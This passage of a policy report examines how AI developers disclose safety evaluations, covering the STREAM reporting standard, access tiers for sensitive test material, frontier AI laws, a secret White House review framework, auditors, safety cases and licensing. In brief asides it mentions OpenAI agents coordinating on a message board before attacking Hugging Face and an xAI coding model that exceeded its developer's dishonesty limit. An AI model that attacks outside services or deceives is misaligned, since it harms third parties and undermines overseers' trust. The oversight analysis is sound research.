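| Uncertainty | yes, with the number of runs | yes, including differences between test and use |
| Tests not run | no | only through the stated scope |

The last row is the biggest gap. STREAM applies only to the tests in a report, so a developer could run five tests, publish the best three and still meet every criterion for those three. Neither list includes the number of candidate models the developer tried, which a reader needs to correct for repeated attempts.

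McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A bad test would score highly if it were well reported, but readers of the report could at least see that the test was bad.

#### Material that can't be published

Publishing a set of weapons prompts could help an attacker, and it would let later models train on the test. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement about them.

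Vishwarupe and colleagues would also make the strength of a claim depend on who can check it:

- Public: anyone can get the prompts, code and scoring rules and rerun the test. The claim has full support.
- Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors see the material, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for withholding the rest. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- Restricted: nobody outside can see the material. Researchers may mention the result as background, but not as evidence that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

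On the hypothetical sheet, the developer could publish the made-up CVs from the bias row. The misuse prompts would need controlled access, as would the privacy test passages, which may contain real people's details. If the developer refused even confidential review of the misuse prompts, it could report that it had tested for misuse but not that the model had passed.

This is hard on a developer with a good reason for secrecy, since the most dangerous tests are also the hardest to share. But a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't make the evidence more credible. The proposal's main weakness is that it would bind only researchers who submit papers to one conference, while developers publish most of their safety claims in system cards, which no conference reviews.

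### How much developers disclose

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one at least partly met each of another eight. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, full details of elicitation, and what results would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

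The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria. The best-documented test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report at least partly met 5 of 19. Later reports may be better, but the three reports scored came from companies that were already unusually open. The three researchers who scored them had also helped write STREAM, though they let the companies comment on the scores.

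One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the earlier model o1 the same score of 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

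Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a broader measure, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave major developers an average score of 40 out of 100. None of the developers adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers couldn't rule out contamination. Twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks that same year, so companies were promising more tests while giving outsiders little means of checking them.

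*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that tracks 101,843 published results for 5,816 models, an average of about 18 per model, and finds systematic gaps in reporting. The tool doesn't assess whether a score meets any safety threshold, because that depends on the country and the use.

Disclosure by Chinese developers appears to be much rarer. The research firm SemiAnalysis found test results for 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, or 3.6%, and only nine of the 31 had results at or before launch. Some of the other 826 may have been tested privately, as DeepSeek was testing for frontier risks internally before it published anything about that work. But a buyer deciding on launch day could consult results for only about 1% of the releases.

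### The Apertus coverage table

The October 2026 report on the Swiss Apertus 1.5 models lists risks that the developers tested only partly or not at all. Neither reporting standard clearly requires such a list. In a table, Xu and colleagues compare their tests with two published lists of AI risks, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from MLCommons. Of the 17 rows, nine are marked "evaluated", four "partially evaluated", one "not completed" and two "mitigated by design". The last, on environmental impact, refers to another part of the report.

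| Risk | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | evaluated | manual tests, and early access for a Swiss government laboratory |
| Harmful bias | evaluated | BBQ and ToxiGen |
| Suicide and self-harm | partially evaluated | some benchmark prompts; the team withheld its manual tests because it couldn't guarantee that they measured the right thing |
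| Nonviolent crimes | partially evaluated | indirect and minimal, partly because laws differ between countries |
| How people relate to the model | not completed | the team didn't integrate the benchmark in time |
| Data privacy | mitigated by design | filtering of personal data and a training method that reduces memorisation |

Admitting that a test wasn't ready in time is unusually candid and more useful to a buyer than saying nothing. A company planning to build a companion chatbot on Apertus, for example, can see that it has to test for emotional dependence itself.

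An entry of "evaluated" shows that somebody ran a test, but not how much the test covered. The weapons row is the clearest example. According to the report's appendix, the manual tests were about an attacker making a weapon at home and left out the production of biological and nuclear weapons, which the team considered impractical for such an attacker. The government laboratory may have covered more, but the appendix doesn't give its findings. The bias row rests on two English-language benchmarks, although the model family supports many languages.

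The privacy row contains no measurement. Filtering personal data and discouraging memorisation should reduce extraction, but "mitigated by design" describes the developers' precautions without showing what an attacker can still extract from the finished model. The equivalent on the invented sheet would be replacing the result of 0 in 10,000 with a description of the training method.

Outsiders can check whether Apertus reproduces passages from its training data because both the weights and the data are public. Anyone with enough computing power can pick passages from the data and try to extract them from the model. For most commercial models, only the developer can run such a test.

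The misuse results are harder to check. Xu and colleagues tested versions of the models with their refusals removed, as they should for downloadable weights, and a manual review could block the release over a single risk that was both likely and severe. But they don't publish the review criteria because doing so could help attackers. Readers can request the review report. In the NeurIPS proposal's terms, the claim that the weapons risk was low enough for release has at most controlled support.

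### What the law requires

Three US states and the EU have laws on the most advanced AI models. The dates below come from a summary that METR updated on 28 July 2026.

| Law | Dates | Main document at release | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force since 1 January 2026 | public summary of the developer's risk assessments and their results | none required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part |
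| New York, RAISE Act | in force from 1 January 2027 | much the same | much the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | in force from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | much the same | independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | full report to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk | outside evaluators for most new frontier models |

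The state laws place most of their duties on companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Code of Practice is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, while Meta declined and has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

These laws mainly cover misuse, one of the three categories on the invented sheet, and only its severe forms. The state laws cover weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI system commits autonomously, and loss of control, all above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Code lists weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. None of these laws requires a developer to test how often its model reveals phone numbers or ranks equally qualified women below men.

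According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code requires developers to document how they reduced bias in their training data and to give this to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model when asked, but they don't have to publish it. Otherwise, privacy and bias fall under separate laws, such as the GDPR and New York City's rules on hiring tools. A developer could therefore delete the privacy and bias rows from the invented sheet without breaking any of the four frontier laws.

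#### Whose threshold the law enforces

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer breaches its own safety framework. Even for the smallest company in the law's upper tier, each fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine may matter less than the publicity.

The Code is closer to a real threshold test. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and may release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also add a safety margin to account for weak elicitation, safeguards that users bypass, and abilities that emerge after the test. But each company chooses its own tiers, and the public may never see the full report that justifies them.

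Illinois' audits will add an outside check, though METR points out that they cover procedure, not safety. The auditor will check whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework. An auditor could have found that xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, but would not have judged whether the limit was sensible. xAI's later framework has no published limit, so an auditor would have much less to compare a model's result against.

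### The White House testing framework

The US government also reviews advanced models under a framework that it hasn't published. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was finished by its 1 August deadline.

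CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but readers can't tell from that description whether the model met a threshold.

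The best argument for secrecy concerns hacking. A commentary in Semafor argues that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable for attack and defence. Publishing what the testers look for could also help developers train models to pass the tests. The commentator doubts that the secrecy hides much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

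The same commentary argues against secrecy on the grounds that governments don't use secret tests to approve medicines or cars. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, has urged the White House to publish the framework, and one of the center's staff told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

Secrecy may also hurt competition, because a small developer can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't seen. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), only the big companies have read the rules, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

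The group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. The government sent 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

The arguments for secrecy justify withholding test prompts and details of security flaws. They are much weaker for the thresholds, the names of the models reviewed and the verdicts. Without publishing a method of attack, the government could announce that a model must not be able to break into a certain kind of network unaided. Until it announces such thresholds, a developer's statement that its model was reviewed is evidence that the developer cooperated, but not that the model is safe.

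### Who could check

If the public can't see all the evidence, the value of a disclosure depends on who has seen that evidence. No one who could check it has both full access to it and full independence from the developer.

| Who checks | Access | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | everything | it earns money from the release |
| A paid auditor | whatever the contract or the law provides | it wants the developer to hire it again |
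| An embedded evaluator | potentially the daily work of training and testing | it depends on the developer's goodwill and may grow close to the staff |
| A government institute | usually the models that developers choose to share | it answers to politicians, who may want the industry to succeed |

#### Paid auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more documents can't solve the problem, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to interview staff and see confidential material, including the model's internals, training records and management decisions. At present, developers often decide when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

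Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A reader who learns only that a disclosure was "independently audited" therefore doesn't know whether the auditor could have detected a lie.

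Lenient auditing was already a problem with New York City's hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. Illinois will forbid auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or tying their fee to the findings. That removes the most obvious incentive for leniency, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Several contributors to the Brundage paper work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, although that doesn't make their argument wrong.

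#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company while it develops and tests a model. Unlike an auditor who arrives just before release, the evaluator could record the threshold before the results come in, count the candidates that failed, and notice if a test disappears from the final report. Such an evaluator could also have asked about the message board that OpenAI's agents were using before they attacked Hugging Face.

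An evaluator's access matters little if they can't report what they find. If the company can end the arrangement or approve every sentence before publication, the evaluator can give useful advice but isn't an independent check. The contract would need to protect the evaluator's right to publish a disagreement, even if the details stay confidential.

#### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need the developer's fees, and it can hold secret information about weapons that a private auditor shouldn't have. But its access to models can still be cut off. In September 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from other testers until American officials considered the models secure, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This affected the UK's AI Security Institute,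 which had relied on early access.

The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that the administration reversed the policy in October. The reversal allows developers to share models but doesn't require them to. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic didn't give the institute the latest version of Mythos and didn't explain why.

CAISSI, the American testing centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report. It had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, and officials later asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the government could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being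 closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators the clearest claim to access. It recommends giving them at least 20 working days with the model before release, and versions with minimal safeguards where security allows. But a developer can skip the outside evaluation if it considers the new model similarly safe to an earlier one, which raises the problem of a moving baseline again.

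The most convincing arrangement would probably combine several of these. An embedded evaluator could watch how the developer produced the evidence, a government institute could test the most dangerous capabilities, and an auditor paid from a common fund could compare the published claim with what both found.

### Safety cases and licensing

A developer could also replace the list of passed thresholds with a different kind of document, or the government could take the release decision away from the developer.

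The strongest argument for a threshold certificate is that it is easy to contradict. Without access to the model, expert judgement or permission, critics could show that xAI had broken its own rule. They can do this only if the developer publishes both the limit and the result.

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its main advantage is that the developer has to explain why a test result supports the conclusion. For the misuse row, a simple version that reuses the invented figures for attacks and their cost could go like this:

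1. The model will receive at most 50 million dangerous requests a year.
2. It will answer at most 0.63% of them, the upper confidence bound from the test, which is 315,000 answers.
3. One unsafe answer in 10,000 leads to an attack that would otherwise have failed, which makes about 32 attacks.
4. Each attack costs $200,000, so the added harm is about $6.3 million a year.
5. That is below the $10 million that society accepts.

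A critic can now dispute a particular step. If one answer in 5,000 leads to an attack, the harm doubles to $12.6 million and the argument fails, although the test result hasn't changed. If real attackers reword their requests but the testers didn't reword theirs, step 2 fails. The invented sheet shows "pass" but none of these assumptions.

The EU's model reports already resemble safety cases, because developers must justify why they consider the risks acceptable. But a long argument can persuade readers without being right, and the developer writes it, chooses the evidence and knows which conclusion it needs. A weak assumption in such an argument may be harder to spot than a score outside a limit, so a safety case needs a critical reviewer even more than a threshold certificate does.

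#### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer can't release a model until a regulator approves it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would first need the regulator's authorisation to train any model above a certain size. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The regulator would then check the results and issue a document setting out the conditions of release.

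The report supports its case with a disaster from 1937. An American company, S.E. Massengill, developed a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug. The liquid passed all the company's tests, which covered flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic. The company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

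The strongest argument for licensing is that a regulator can insist on a test the developer left out and refuse approval if the evidence is missing. The burden of proof then lies with the company that wants to release the model, and the limit on acceptable harm no longer depends on what its competitors do. Because the licensing scheme begins before training, it could also cover some of the harm during development.

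But a regulator needs to know what to test for. The main challenges listed in *Certified Safe* include writing a complete set of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Toxicologists in 1937 already knew how to find the poison, but for many AI risks a regulator would have to use the same indicators and uncertain thresholds as the developers. *Certified Safe* also warns that companies might use unapproved models internally, that a limit based on computing power might miss dangerous smaller models, and that the approval process could delay useful ones.
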